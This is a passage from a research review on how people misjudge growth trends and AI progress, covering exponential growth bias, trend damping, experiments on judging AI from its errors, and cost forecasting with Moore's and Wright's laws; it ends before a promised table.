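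In the opening study, participants guessed the total number of cases on each of the past five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so their average estimates formed an almost straight line and understated the growth over the period by 45.7%. They were recalling numbers that had been in the news all week, not predicting future ones. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, but they also gave higher numbers for the early days, so they can't simply have thought that the outbreak was small.

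Lammers and colleagues then tried to correct the error. They told a randomly chosen half of a new group that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase, and that the number of patients kept doubling every three days. These participants drew a steeper curve, though still not as steep as the real one, and they supported social distancing more than the control group did. But the control group wasn't told about the doubling, which is alarming in itself and could have raised support without improving anyone's grasp of exponential growth.

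The last study dealt with this problem. All participants learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. Half first wrote down estimates for days 3, 6, 9 and 12. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of participants who estimated only day 15, and they were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown. A statistical analysis suggested that the higher estimates accounted for the difference in support.

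The effects on support are less certain than the effects on the estimates. Chance alone would produce differences in support at least this large about once in 50 tries in one study and once in 40 in the other. Together, the two results are fairly convincing evidence that the effect exists, but they provide little evidence of its size.

It's also unclear how well the correction would work for other subjects. Earlier attempts to correct the bias had mostly failed, and Lammers and colleagues suggest that theirs worked because the virus was personally important and constantly in the news. But *Is my visualization better than yours?* cites work by Romano and colleagues in which the relevance of the topic made little or no difference.

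The correction also taught people to work out where the current rate would lead, but forecasting requires judging whether that rate will last. By the end of March the United States had about 200,000 cases. If cases had kept doubling every three days, there would have been 6.4 million by mid-April. The confirmed count was then well under a million, because the doubling time had lengthened as people stayed at home. An April forecaster who had fully overcome exponential growth bias, and knew nothing else, would have overestimated the count by a factor of more than six.

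### Why people flatten trends

People tend to flatten a trend when they extend it, guessing too low when it rises and too high when it falls. Psychologists call this trend damping. Expecting growth to slow may be sensible, since real growth often does. *Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) sets out three explanations for the habit.

- **Under-adjustment.** People start from the last value they saw, or from the average of the series, and move away from it in the right direction but not far enough.
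- **Context.** People pull each forecast towards the average of the trends they have met during the experiment. Most experiments mix rising and falling series, so this average is close to flat.
- **Adaptation.** People have learned from life outside the laboratory how steep trends usually are and how they usually develop, and they pull their forecasts towards that.

These explanations predict different errors when a trend is already levelling off. If people always adjust too little, they should guess too low for every rising series. But people who pull their forecasts towards a typical trend should guess too high when the series is flatter than the typical one. Harvey and Reimers named this second error "anti-damping", and nobody had demonstrated it before.

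Their first experiment ran online and collected 793 sets of answers. Participants played an adviser to a company, looked at 50 past sales figures on a graph and marked where they expected the next eight. The underlying curves had the form

$$y = 50 + 300\left(\frac{x}{50}\right)^{k}$$

where $y$ is the height on the screen in pixels and $x$ runs from 1 to 50 over the past figures. Before the experimenters added noise, every curve reached the same height, 350 pixels, at the last figure shown. Only the shape of the approach differed. With $k = 2$ the curve is getting steeper and rises another 104 pixels over the next eight steps. With $k = 0.2$ it has nearly levelled off and rises just 9.

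In this experiment and the next, people's forecasts overshot when the series was slowing down or had only a shallow slope, a pattern called anti-damping. Under-adjustment can't explain this, because someone who moves too little from the last point never overshoots.

Forecasts also depended on which other curves participants saw, as both the context and adaptation explanations predict. Some participants saw the curves with $k = 1.5$ and $k = 2$ among other accelerating curves, while others saw the same two among flatter ones, and the two groups' forecasts for these curves differed. A third experiment distinguished between these explanations by having each person forecast from a single series, with no others to compare it with. People still damped steep trends and, to a lesser degree, anti-damped shallow ones.

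Harvey and Reimers conclude that people already have a sense of how fast things normally grow when they enter an experiment. They reached this conclusion by ruling out other explanations, and didn't measure what kinds of growth their participants had experienced. Describing the data as company sales probably also encourages people to draw on their knowledge of business, where few products' sales keep accelerating indefinitely. Still, adaptation to familiar growth rates explains why people forecast both too high and too low, which the simpler idea that people can't grasp growth does not.

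#### When damping improves a forecast

Damping makes sense where growth runs into limits. Harvey and Reimers note that many quantities tend to follow S-shaped curves, including populations of animals and plants, tumours, the spread of technologies and changes in energy use.

Statisticians have found that damping also improves computer forecasts. Gardner and McKenzie compared two versions of a standard method on 1,001 real series from a forecasting competition. One version continued the trend in a straight line, and the other gradually flattened it. The version that flattened the trend was more accurate at longer range. A later comparison on 3,003 series had the same result. Damping should also be stronger when the data are noisy, because a noisy series gives weaker evidence of its trend. People do damp noisy series more.

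A participant whom Wagenaar and Sagaria counted as badly biased might have been damping the trend, which works for most series but does badly when a quantity keeps growing exponentially for decades. To know whether damping will help, forecasters need to know something about what drives the growth, and they can rarely learn that from past values alone.

### Neglect of acceleration

Forecasters also have to revise their expectations when something unexpected happens. For example, an unforeseen jump in carbon dioxide emissions would make global temperatures rise faster, while an unforeseen cut would slow the rise. Ostinelli and Luna (2024), in *Acceleration Neglect in Trend Extrapolations*, found that people account less for how much an event can speed up a trend than for how much it can slow one down. Ostinelli and Luna attribute this to a naive understanding of physics, in which people think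 of a trend as a moving object with momentum.

Underreacting to news that should steepen a trend is a different mistake from exponential growth bias, because someone could continue a curve perfectly and still adjust it too little after such news. Expecting growth to hit natural limits doesn't obviously justify the mistake either, since the news is about a change in what drives the trend. If the finding holds for AI, people would raise their expectations too little on hearing that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research, and would be less likely to underreact to news of a chip shortage.

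### Over-extending recent changes

Research on financial markets shows nearly the opposite of the excessive caution about change that the findings above might suggest. *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (Greenwood and Shleifer, 2014) examined six sources of data on investors' expectations of the stock market between 1963 and 2011. Investors extended the recent trend, expecting high returns when recent returns had been high and share prices were already high. Economists' models tended to imply low returns at those times, because a share that is expensive relative to the company's profits or dividends usually returns less.

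Surveys of investors can't fully settle whether this is a mistake, since nobody knows the true process behind share prices. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, therefore moved the question into an experiment, where participants forecast random series that a computer had generated. Each series wandered around a fixed average $\mu$ according to a rule of this kind:

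$$x_{t+1} = \mu + \rho\,(x_t - \mu) + \text{noise}$$

The number $\rho$ measures persistence, or how much of today's departure from the average is left tomorrow. At $\rho = 0$ today's value says nothing about tomorrow's, and at $\rho = 1$ the series never tends to return. The best forecast $h$ steps ahead is

$$\mu + \rho^{h}(x_t - \mu)$$

Participants put too much weight on the latest value. Their overreaction was stronger for less persistent series and for forecasts further ahead.

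People who overestimate a series' persistence exaggerate its departure from the average by a larger factor the further ahead they forecast. Suppose a series has an average of 100, currently stands at 120 and has a persistence of 0.5. The best forecast is 110 for the next step and about 100.6 for five steps ahead. A forecaster who takes the persistence to be 0.8 treats a temporary rise as more lasting than it is, and predicts 116 and 106.6. The predicted departure from the average is 1.6 times as large as it should be at one step and more than ten times as large at five.

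Afrouzi and colleagues attribute the overreaction to the effort of using older information. People already have the latest value in mind, but they have to work to recall and weigh the rest. Psychologists had seen something similar in experiments. Harvey and Reimers note that people's forecasts move too little from the last data point back towards the average of the series.

### When to expect each error

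Forecasts that stay too close to the last value can be too low or too high. If a series is climbing steeply, the next values lie well above the last one, so the forecast is too low. If the series only fluctuates around an average and the last value happened to be high, the next values will probably be lower, so the forecast is too high.

That can't be the whole explanation, because people also overshoot when a rising curve is levelling off. A broader one is that people blend the trend they see with the trend they are used to. Harvey and Reimers point out that this is the sensible thing to do when the data leave the trend uncertain. If $s$ is the growth rate in the data, $\bar{s}$ the rate a person regards as normal and $w$ the weight they put on the data, they expect growth of

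$$\hat{s} = w s + (1-w)\,\bar{s}$$

Someone who regards 10% annual growth as normal might give equal weight to that rate and the rate they observe. After seeing a quantity double every year, they would expect 55% annual growth and predict that it will be about 9 times as large in five years, while continued doubling would make it 32 times as large. After seeing a quantity grow by 2% a year, the same person would expect 6%, which is too high. A similar blend could explain the results of the experiments on noisy series, if people are used to changes that last for a while and so expect temporary changes to last too.

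On this account, people should underestimate a quantity that grows much faster than most things in their lives, especially when they see it as a percentage rate or on a linear axis. They should overestimate growth that is already slowing as it nears a limit, and overreact to the latest value of anything that fluctuates without a lasting trend. These errors usually grow as people forecast further ahead, and answering a 2026 poll about 2030 means forecasting fairly far ahead.

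Measures of AI progress include examples of each kind. METR's time horizon has at least doubled every year on average, a rate far outside ordinary experience, and the experiments suggest that people who see only its early values would guess too low. MMLU scores were approaching their cap by 2023, so someone who extended the earlier rise would have guessed too high. News about AI is more like the noisy series. An impressive launch one month and an embarrassing failure the next may be weak evidence of the underlying trend, yet people could take either one as a sign of where AI is heading. One person could therefore expect too little from AI over a decade and too much in the month after a launch.

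## How do people judge AI from what they see of it?

People may make the same errors in judging AI as they do in extending graphs and number series. Their wishes may also affect their judgment, because some people badly want the technology to succeed or to stop. Nathan Meikle, a business researcher, ran six studies to find out.

Meikle (2018), in *Unaware or Unaccepting*, expected exponential growth bias to make people underestimate AI's progress. He also expected people to reject the unpleasant consequences of that progress because of motivated reasoning, which means judging a claim partly by whether one wants it to be true. He recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments (here, 10 to 30 cents).

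### Dates for what AI had already done

On 19 September 2017, Meikle asked 213 people when they expected computers or robots to be able to do each of twelve tasks, and told them that some of the dates might already have passed. Meikle judged that computers had clearly done four of the tasks already, but the median answer for each of those four was a future date.

| Task | Year achieved, according to Meikle | Median answer | Answered "never" |
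|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a human in an image-matching contest | 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
| Beat a professional poker player | 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2017 | 2020 | 5% |

It was debatable whether computers had managed four more tasks, such as writing news articles that 100 random people couldn't tell from human ones. The median answers were 2025 for translation and 2030 for news articles, music and computer programs. More than half of the participants answered "never" for two tasks that computers clearly hadn't managed, writing a blockbuster screenplay and founding a religion.

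Most participants evidently didn't know what AI could already do, but that doesn't mean they extrapolated badly. A program had beaten professional poker players only that year, and someone who missed the news could reasonably guess that this was still a few years away. Their answer for identifying types of cancer was 14 years late, which looks much worse, but Meikle's evidence that AI could already do this is thin. He cites a 2016 television report on IBM's Watson system, which picked the same treatments as doctors in 99% of cases, though choosing a treatment is a different task from identifying the type of cancer.

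Another 388 people estimated when AI would reach bigger milestones, and this time the prediction failed. Meikle compared their answers with those AI experts had given to the same questions some years earlier.

| Milestone | Public, 50% chance | Experts, 50% chance | Public, 90% chance | Experts, 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do most human professions as well as a typical person | 2040 | 2045 | 2055 | 2075 |
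| AI passes for human in an hour of typed conversation | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2075 |

He had expected the public to name later dates than the experts, but the public named earlier ones. He couldn't test the differences statistically because he didn't have the experts' individual answers, and only 21 experts, all at one conference in 2009, had been asked the conversation question. Still, these results don't suggest that the public thought human-level AI was further off than the experts did.

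People underestimated what AI could already do, yet expected human-level AI sooner than the experts did. A preference for round numbers could explain both, as it might in the AIMS survey. Nearly all of the median answers in the two studies end in a 0 or a 5, and someone who answers "2030" for anything that sounds advanced will give too late a date for cancer diagnosis and an earlier date than the experts for human-level AI.

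In a pilot study, Meikle asked 100 people when self-driving cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States. Their median answer was 2055. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, had told him 2025 or 2030 and called himself more pessimistic than most experts. Meikle took this gap as a sign that the public would be surprised by how soon the change came. But at the end of 2026 self-driving cars cover far less than 90% of US miles, and the public's date may well prove more accurate than the experts'.

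### Accepting the growth and resisting the result

In another of Meikle's studies, 802 people chose the growth rate themselves. They first picked one of six statements about how humans and computers compare today, ranging from humans being a million times more intelligent to computers being a million times more intelligent. Then they picked the rate at which computers become more intelligent each year: 1%, 25%, 50%, 100% or 250%. If $r$ is the ratio of computer to human intelligence today and $g$ the yearly growth rate, the ratio after 50 years is

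$$r(1+g)^{50}$$

A participant who thought humans were 1,000 times more intelligent than computers, and that computers improve by 50% a year, was told that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans in 50 years. The participant then rated their agreement with that statement from 1 to 7. A second group answered the same questions with "chimpanzee" in place of "human".

Average agreement was 4.29 for humans and 4.54 for chimpanzees. Meikle attributes the difference to motivated reasoning, since people have no stake in staying ahead of chimpanzees. Among the 318 participants who chose one of the three fastest growth rates, the averages were further apart, at 4.31 for humans and 4.89 for chimpanzees.

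A quarter of a point is a small difference when individual answers typically vary by about 1.6 points. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about chimpanzees would agree more about 54% of the time. Both averages are above the scale's midpoint of 4, so even the people who read about humans leaned slightly towards accepting the result on average.

The result also has a possible explanation besides wishful thinking. Chimpanzees are easier to outdo than humans, so the claim about them is more believable whatever one hopes for. Participants chose their own starting ratios, which should have allowed for this, but the smallest gap they could choose was a factor of 100, so anyone who thought humans and computers were roughly level couldn't say so. The comparison among the 318 is weaker still, because they picked their growth rate after reading about either humans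 or chimpanzees, and the people who picked a fast rate in one group may differ from those who did so in the other.

It is also consistent to choose a growth rate and doubt the long-run result it implies. Participants were asked how fast computers are improving now, and they never said that this rate would last for 50 years. Doubling every year for that long multiplies a quantity by about a quadrillion. Participants who doubt that result may be assuming that growth will slow, an assumption that often improves forecasts.

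#### The same forecast with a bad outcome

In Meikle's next study, which left out the arithmetic, 639 participants each read four forecasts, wrote a paragraph on how they would feel if each came true, and rated their agreement. One forecast was that computers or robots will be capable of most of today's human tasks by 2060. Some participants read only that, some also read that it would give people the freedom to pursue their passions, and others also read that it would create mass unemployment. Average agreement across the four forecasts was 4.16 for the plain versions, 4.15 for those with a good outcome and 3.66 for those with a bad one.

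Logic could explain part of this drop. "Computers will do most tasks and cause mass unemployment" is a stronger claim than its first half, and someone who expects new jobs to appear should agree with it less. But the version about freedom is also a stronger claim, and agreement with it didn't fall. Either people find freedom more plausible than mass unemployment, or wanting it to be true offset the expected drop. Adding good outcomes didn't raise agreement above the plain version, so people seem to be resisting bad news more than eagerly believing good news.

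The last study, with 909 people, tested whether motivated reasoning and exponential growth bias make each other worse. Participants read that computers would either "help humans complete" or "replace humans in" a growing number of jobs, until they reached essentially all US jobs. The number grew by 50,000, 10% or 50% a year, with completion dates given as 4516, 2101 and 2055, although growth of 50% a year would actually get there by about 2038. Agreement averaged 4.09 when computers helped and everyone prospered, and 3.48 when they replaced people and caused poverty. The claim that computers will help with every job is much weaker than the claim that they will replace everyone, so again wishful thinking may not fully explain the difference.

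Agreement also fell as growth got faster, from 3.99 to 3.63. Meikle had predicted this as a bias, but anything is less likely to have happened by 2055 than by 4516. Oddly, participants seem to have cared little about the extra 2,461 years. The two biases didn't reinforce each other, because people resisted the bad outcome about as much when growth was slow as when it was fast. Meikle notes that the sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

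#### How much can these experiments show?

Meikle and Bonner's *Unaware and Unaccepting*, published in a psychology journal in 2024, reports two experiments on why people underestimate AI. According to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*, several hundred Americans took part, and they resisted the unwelcome implications even of growth rates they had predicted themselves. Meikle says there that most people conclude AI won't surpass them because they don't want it to. To show how badly intuition handles exponential growth, he says that a penny doubled 64 times comes to more than $184 billion, but the correct figure is about $184 quadrillion.

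The Mechanical Turk samples averaged about 36 years old and were roughly 60% female, so the dates they gave don't represent the views of the whole country. The comparisons between groups are more trustworthy because they don't depend on a representative sample. They make it fairly likely that people agree less with a forecast when the outcome is unpleasant, by about a quarter to half a point out of seven. That could tilt public opinion about AI, but it would hardly be enough to explain the gap between the public's expectations and those of Anthropic's staff.

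Motivated reasoning can presumably also make people too optimistic about AI if they like it or stand to profit from it. *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* describes two experiments in which German citizens' attitudes to AI caused substantial motivated reasoning in all three policy areas tested. But the experiments were about the use of AI in public services, not how fast AI is improving.

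### When a task is easy for people but hard for AI

Most people judge AI by seeing it get something right or wrong, and never have to think about its growth rate. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose that people judge AI roughly as they would judge another person, assuming that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI. They call this human projection.

Their model starts from a sensible way to judge people. Everyone has some level of ability, every task has some level of difficulty, and success is more likely when ability is high or difficulty is low. An observer who doesn't know someone's ability can then learn more from some results than from others. Suppose that a student is equally likely to be strong or weak, with the made-up chances below. If a result has probability $p_s$ for a strong student and $p_w$ for a weak one, the observer should now believe that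 the student is strong with probability

$$\frac{p_s}{p_s + p_w}$$

| What the observer sees | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | New belief that the student is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy question | 2% | 20% | 9% |
| Fails a hard question | 40% | 90% | 31% |
| Passes an easy question | 98% | 80% | 55% |
| Passes a hard question | 60% | 10% | 86% |

People think much less of someone who fails an easy question and much more of someone who passes a hard one. Passing an easy question or failing a hard one changes their opinion far less. This way of judging works well for students but badly for an AI whose errors don't follow human ideas of difficulty, such as one that passes a business-school exam and then miscounts the letters in "strawberry".

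To test whether people reason like this about AI, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. They measured each question's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. But it did worse than people on the questions people find easy. Across all the questions, its success was unrelated to how hard they were for people, so a mistake on an easy question revealed no more about its mathematical ability than a mistake on a hard one.

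In an experiment with 1,133 people, 911 predicted ChatGPT's answers and 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen person. They earned money for accuracy. Those predicting ChatGPT expected it to do worse on questions that are hard for humans, but the effect was about half as strong as it was for those predicting a person. Participants then saw the result of one other question. A failure lowered their expectations more if that question was easy for humans, and a success raised them more if it was hard.

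So people can underrate an AI after one silly error or overrate it after one brilliant answer. In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), Davies and Roy-Stang suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that people may similarly judge the entire field of AI by whichever example comes to mind. There are probably limits to how far people generalise. Dreyfuss and Raux cite work by Vafa and colleagues in which people generalised from a model's ability in mathematics to its ability in physics, but not to its knowledge of literature.

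#### All or nothing

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that experience may not correct these mistakes. In their model, a firm has to give each of two tasks to a person or to an AI. If its managers see the AI beat people at the hard task, they conclude that it has more ability and must therefore be better at the easy task too. Using AI for only one of the two tasks is never a stable choice, even when it would be the most profitable.

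Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with two types of questions. People answered 78% of the easier ones and 23% of the harder ones correctly, while the AI answered 66% of each type correctly. Participants assigned 60 questions, one at a time, to people or the AI and saw whether each was answered correctly. They then chose who should answer ten questions of each type. The best choice was to give the easier questions to people and the harder ones to the AI, which would produce an average of 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 if the AI answered everything and 10.1 if people did.

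When the AI had a name and seemed to type its answers, 34% of participants gave it everything and 55% made the best choice. When it was presented as a "black box", 15% gave it everything and 73% made the best choice. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the more human appearance seems to have encouraged people to judge the AI as they would a person.

Dreyfuss and Raux also work out how human projection affects adoption as AI keeps improving. At first it delays adoption, because failures at easy tasks put people off. Once people do adopt AI, they use it even for tasks that humans still do better. Such a person could see almost no progress for years and then suddenly conclude that AI can do everything.

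#### The parenting chatbot

A school mathematics test is an artificial setting, so Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData that answers questions about pregnancy and parenting. Most of its answers are very useful, but it sometimes misreads a question and answers a different one. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install the seat, or on brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but the first is a misunderstanding that a person might have.

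The experimenters collected pairs of real conversations in which users asked the same question in different words and Dewey failed both times. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but one as much more reasonable than the other. The experimenters then showed 451 current and expectant parents the reasonable failures and another 454 the unreasonable ones.

Both kinds of failure lowered people's opinion of Dewey, but after unreasonable failures the fall in expected performance was 80% larger and the fall in trust was 75% larger. At the end, participants could choose a link to Dewey or to parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable failures, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Only 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second then used it, or about 15 and 6 people, so the effect on behaviour is much less certain than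 the effect on opinions.

Participants saw only failures that the experimenters had picked and couldn't know how good Dewey usually was, so it was understandable that they treated a bizarre answer as a bad sign. The experiment shows how much an error's strangeness can affect people's judgment when the answers are equally useful. People who share screenshots of chatbot blunders also pick the strangest ones, so anyone who knows AI mainly through those screenshots would probably rate it far too low.

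### How much time does AI save?

Using AI can lead people to expect too much of it, even though it should in principle give them a better idea of it than screenshots do. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied short tasks such as adding numbers, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you message. They asked 600 US adults to predict how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Another 1,001 US adults did the tasks, some alone and some with the chatbot, while a hidden timer ran.

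| Average time per task | Alone | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted well how long they would take without AI, but with AI they took twice as long as they expected. Writing the prompt took 49 seconds on average, and getting and reading the reply took another 38. On the easier half of the tasks, which included adding 27 and 56, people who used AI were 10 seconds slower than people who worked alone. Across all tasks, people who used AI were 7.5 seconds faster, but that difference could be due to chance.

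Yu and colleagues then asked whether practice helps. In a third study, with 592 people, some participants first did two tasks with AI and others did them alone. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They also agreed less that working alone was faster, so the experience had made their judgement worse, although participants generally still agreed that working alone was faster for easy tasks. The experimenters measured this only minutes later, and nobody knows whether the effect would last.

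These people overestimated how much the chatbot helped them, not what it can do, since it could easily add 27 and 56. But someone who feels that AI has halved their working time could easily take that as evidence of how powerful it has become. People who do long and difficult tasks may save far more time than Yu's participants did, and their sense of how much AI helps may be more accurate. They can also be wrong, however. Yu and colleagues cite an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which AI slowed professional software developers by 19%, contrary to expectations. Coding agents have improved so much since then that the 19% figure itself is probably out of date.

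Experience can also lower expectations. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) had teams of students write one-page research proposals, either with AI or with only human teammates, and revise them a week later. Those who worked with AI thought it helped more than they had expected but saved less time. This is weak evidence because it comes from 19 people at most. Perhaps a week on a real project gives people a better sense of where their time goes than two tasks lasting about a minute each.

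### Judging AI by an older or weaker version

People also differ in which AI they have used. In a blog post at the end of 2023, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. When Mollick asked audiences which version of ChatGPT they had used, nearly everyone raised a hand for the free one, but almost nobody did for GPT-4, then the best model and available only to paying customers. He thought that because OpenAI gave away the "bad" AI, most people couldn't see why a minority found the technology so important.

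Few people pay for AI even now. Bank of America's customer data suggest that about 3% of US households were paying in February 2026, according to KBIA's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026). Market Business News' *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* uses a much larger set of card records and gives a figure of 2.9% of consumers in April, most of them on entry-level plans. Illingworth (2026), in *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It*, cites a PNC Bank figure of about 2% of households. The two banks report very different growth, with Bank of America seeing a rise of around 10% in a year and PNC one of around 155%.

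These figures understate the public's access to the best AI. They leave out everyone whose employer or university pays for their access, and free users also get some access to better models. KBIA reports that OpenAI let free users send ten messages every five hours to its default model before moving them to a weaker one.

People who use only free AI services mostly miss agents, which often require a paid plan. In *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing* (Eadicicco, 2026), Emily DeJeu of Carnegie Mellon University calls it "misguided" to judge AI's capabilities from free services alone. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, compares the free versions to an eager but inexperienced intern and the paid ones to a seasoned, hard-working one. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI writing company, has compared judging AI by free ChatGPT to judging smartphones by a flip phone.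 Some experts told Eadicicco they doubted Shumer's stories of what paid AI had done for him. He had been vague about the details, and in 2024 he had apologised after researchers accused him of exaggerating the performance of his company's model.

*In defense of not paying for AI* (2026) argues instead that the free versions are fine. Both positions may be right, since a free chatbot can be good enough for planning a holiday and still be a poor guide to what the best agents can do. Paying doesn't guarantee a more accurate impression, because a subscriber who asks only for recipes may notice little difference.

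Many people may not realise that they are using an old model. Willison (2026) pointed out in April 2026 that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a model from the GPT-4o era, far weaker than the company's best. Its stated knowledge cutoff was April 2024. People might reasonably assume that the AI they can talk to is the cleverest one. Willison quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who contrasted voice mode's blunders on simple questions with a paid coding agent that could work coherently for an hour. Someone who compared voice mode that spring with the ChatGPT of 2024 would have concluded that AI had not improved in two years.

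There is little direct evidence on how much this affects people's beliefs. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 71% of people who used generative AI daily called AI just the latest in a long line of technological advances that people will learn to use to improve their lives, compared with 35% of people who never used it (BetaNews, *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't*, 2025). These figures don't establish that using AI makes it look less revolutionary, because the alternative answer was that AI is very different from earlier technologies and threatens to harm people. Daily users who thought AI was both revolutionary and beneficial had no answer that fit their view. People who already like AI are also more likely to use it every day.

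Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closer to the question because it assigned models at random. In the experiment, 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings in an office marketplace. In two of the four rounds, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People with Opus completed about two more deals. When both models sold the same item, Opus got $3.64 more on average. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

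The employees hardly noticed the difference between the models. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these rounds and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that chance would often produce. They were judging a few small trades without knowing which model had made them, and a harder job might have exposed the difference. But they work at an AI company, and a member of the public using a free chatbot would probably find it at least as hard to tell from its answers how far it was behind the best models.

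## How well has extrapolation worked for earlier technologies?

Someone who reads a trend perfectly will still predict badly if the trend changes. Researchers have measured how often that happens by going back to old data and forecasts. Steadily falling costs have been fairly predictable, at least a few years ahead. Exact dates, effects on society, and records for speed or distance have been much harder to predict.

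### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1975 Gordon Moore lengthened the doubling time he expected for the density of components on a chip from one year to two, which is growth of about 41% a year. Fitting more transistors on a chip also makes each one cheaper, and researchers now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

$$p_t = p_0 e^{-mt}$$

Here $p_0$ is the starting cost and $m$ sets how fast it falls. In the data used in *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year, or by a factor of roughly 100 million over 38 years. The cost of solar panels fell by about 10% a year, and the cost of milk by about 2%.

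Wright's law is older. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, proposed that the cost of an aeroplane falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output doubles, where cumulative output is the total number made so far. If $x$ is that total and $c_1$ the cost of the first unit, then

$$c(x) = c_1 x^{-w}$$

and each doubling cuts the cost by a share of $1 - 2^{-w}$. Wright considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design, as workers gained experience and better tools, according to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016). Others have since applied the law to products whose designs keep changing. For solar panels, PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026) gives a price cut of 26% per doubling between 1976 and 2025. Ten doublings at that rate would cut the price by 95%.

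If Wright's law is right, buying more solar panels makes them cheaper sooner, whereas a buyer can wait if costs simply fall with time. But the two laws give the same forecasts whenever output grows exponentially. For example, if cumulative output doubles every three years and costs fall by just under 10% a year, costs fall by about 26% with each doubling, and nobody could tell from the numbers whether time or experience was responsible.

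### Testing the laws on past data

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws and several rivals on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer. For each past year, they fitted each law to the earlier data and compared its forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. Output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, so the two laws were almost certain to perform similarly. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law's forecast was badly wrong, the other's usually was too, and in the same direction.

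In forecasts by Nagy and colleagues, the technology mattered about ten times as much as the law used to forecast it. A formula that combined both laws fit past costs well but forecast so poorly that they dropped it from the comparison. A close fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that a formula will predict well.

Their results also suggest that computing is less of a special case than Bill Gates implied when he called exponential improvement rare and said that "we've all been spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model". Many ordinary products improve exponentially, but so slowly that few people notice.

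#### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond studied 53 technologies and worked out how far wrong a forecast is likely to be. In their simplest model, the logarithm of the cost falls by the same amount every year, plus or minus a random surprise. The surprises don't cancel out, because next year's change starts from wherever this year's price ended up. If $K$ is the typical size of a yearly surprise, $m$ now stands for the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and $\tau$ is the number of years ahead, the average squared error is roughly

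$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The $\tau$ term comes from accumulated surprises, and the $\tau^2/m$ term comes from misjudging the trend. Misjudging the trend becomes the larger source of error when forecasters look further ahead than the period their data cover, which for METR's time horizons starts only in 2019. With data on five past changes, the typical error is about three times as large five years ahead as one year ahead, five times as large at ten years and nine times as large at twenty.

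They checked this against 6,391 forecasts for up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with distance much as the formula implies, but they were larger than it predicts, because a surprise in one year tends to carry over into the next. When they allowed for this carryover, the formula matched the errors well. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there was some evidence that progress had been slower than predicted, though few technologies had long enough records to test this. The technologies that improved fastest also had the least regular trends, so forecasts for them need to allow for a wider range of outcomes.

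These tests probably make extrapolation look more reliable than it is. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten consecutive years of data on both cost and output, which excludes products that failed early. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no clear improvement over the whole period, but a forecaster in the middle of that period wouldn't have known which ones to remove. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year in their data.

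### A worked forecast of solar panel prices

In 2013 a solar panel cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Farmer and Lafond estimated from 33 past yearly changes that the logarithm of the price was falling by 0.10 a year, with typical surprises of 0.15. Twelve years of the same trend gives a central forecast for 2025 of

$$0.82 \times e^{-0.10 \times 12} \approx 0.25$$

dollars per watt. For the error range, the formula above gives a typical error in the logarithm of $0.15\sqrt{12 + 144/33}$, or about 0.61, and the carry-over between years raises that to about 0.82. (That this equals the starting price is a coincidence.) A 95% range extends two of these errors either way, and $e^{2 \times 0.82}$ is about 5.1, so the price should lie between a fifth of the central forecast and five times it. The same calculation for other years gives the table below, in 2013 dollars.

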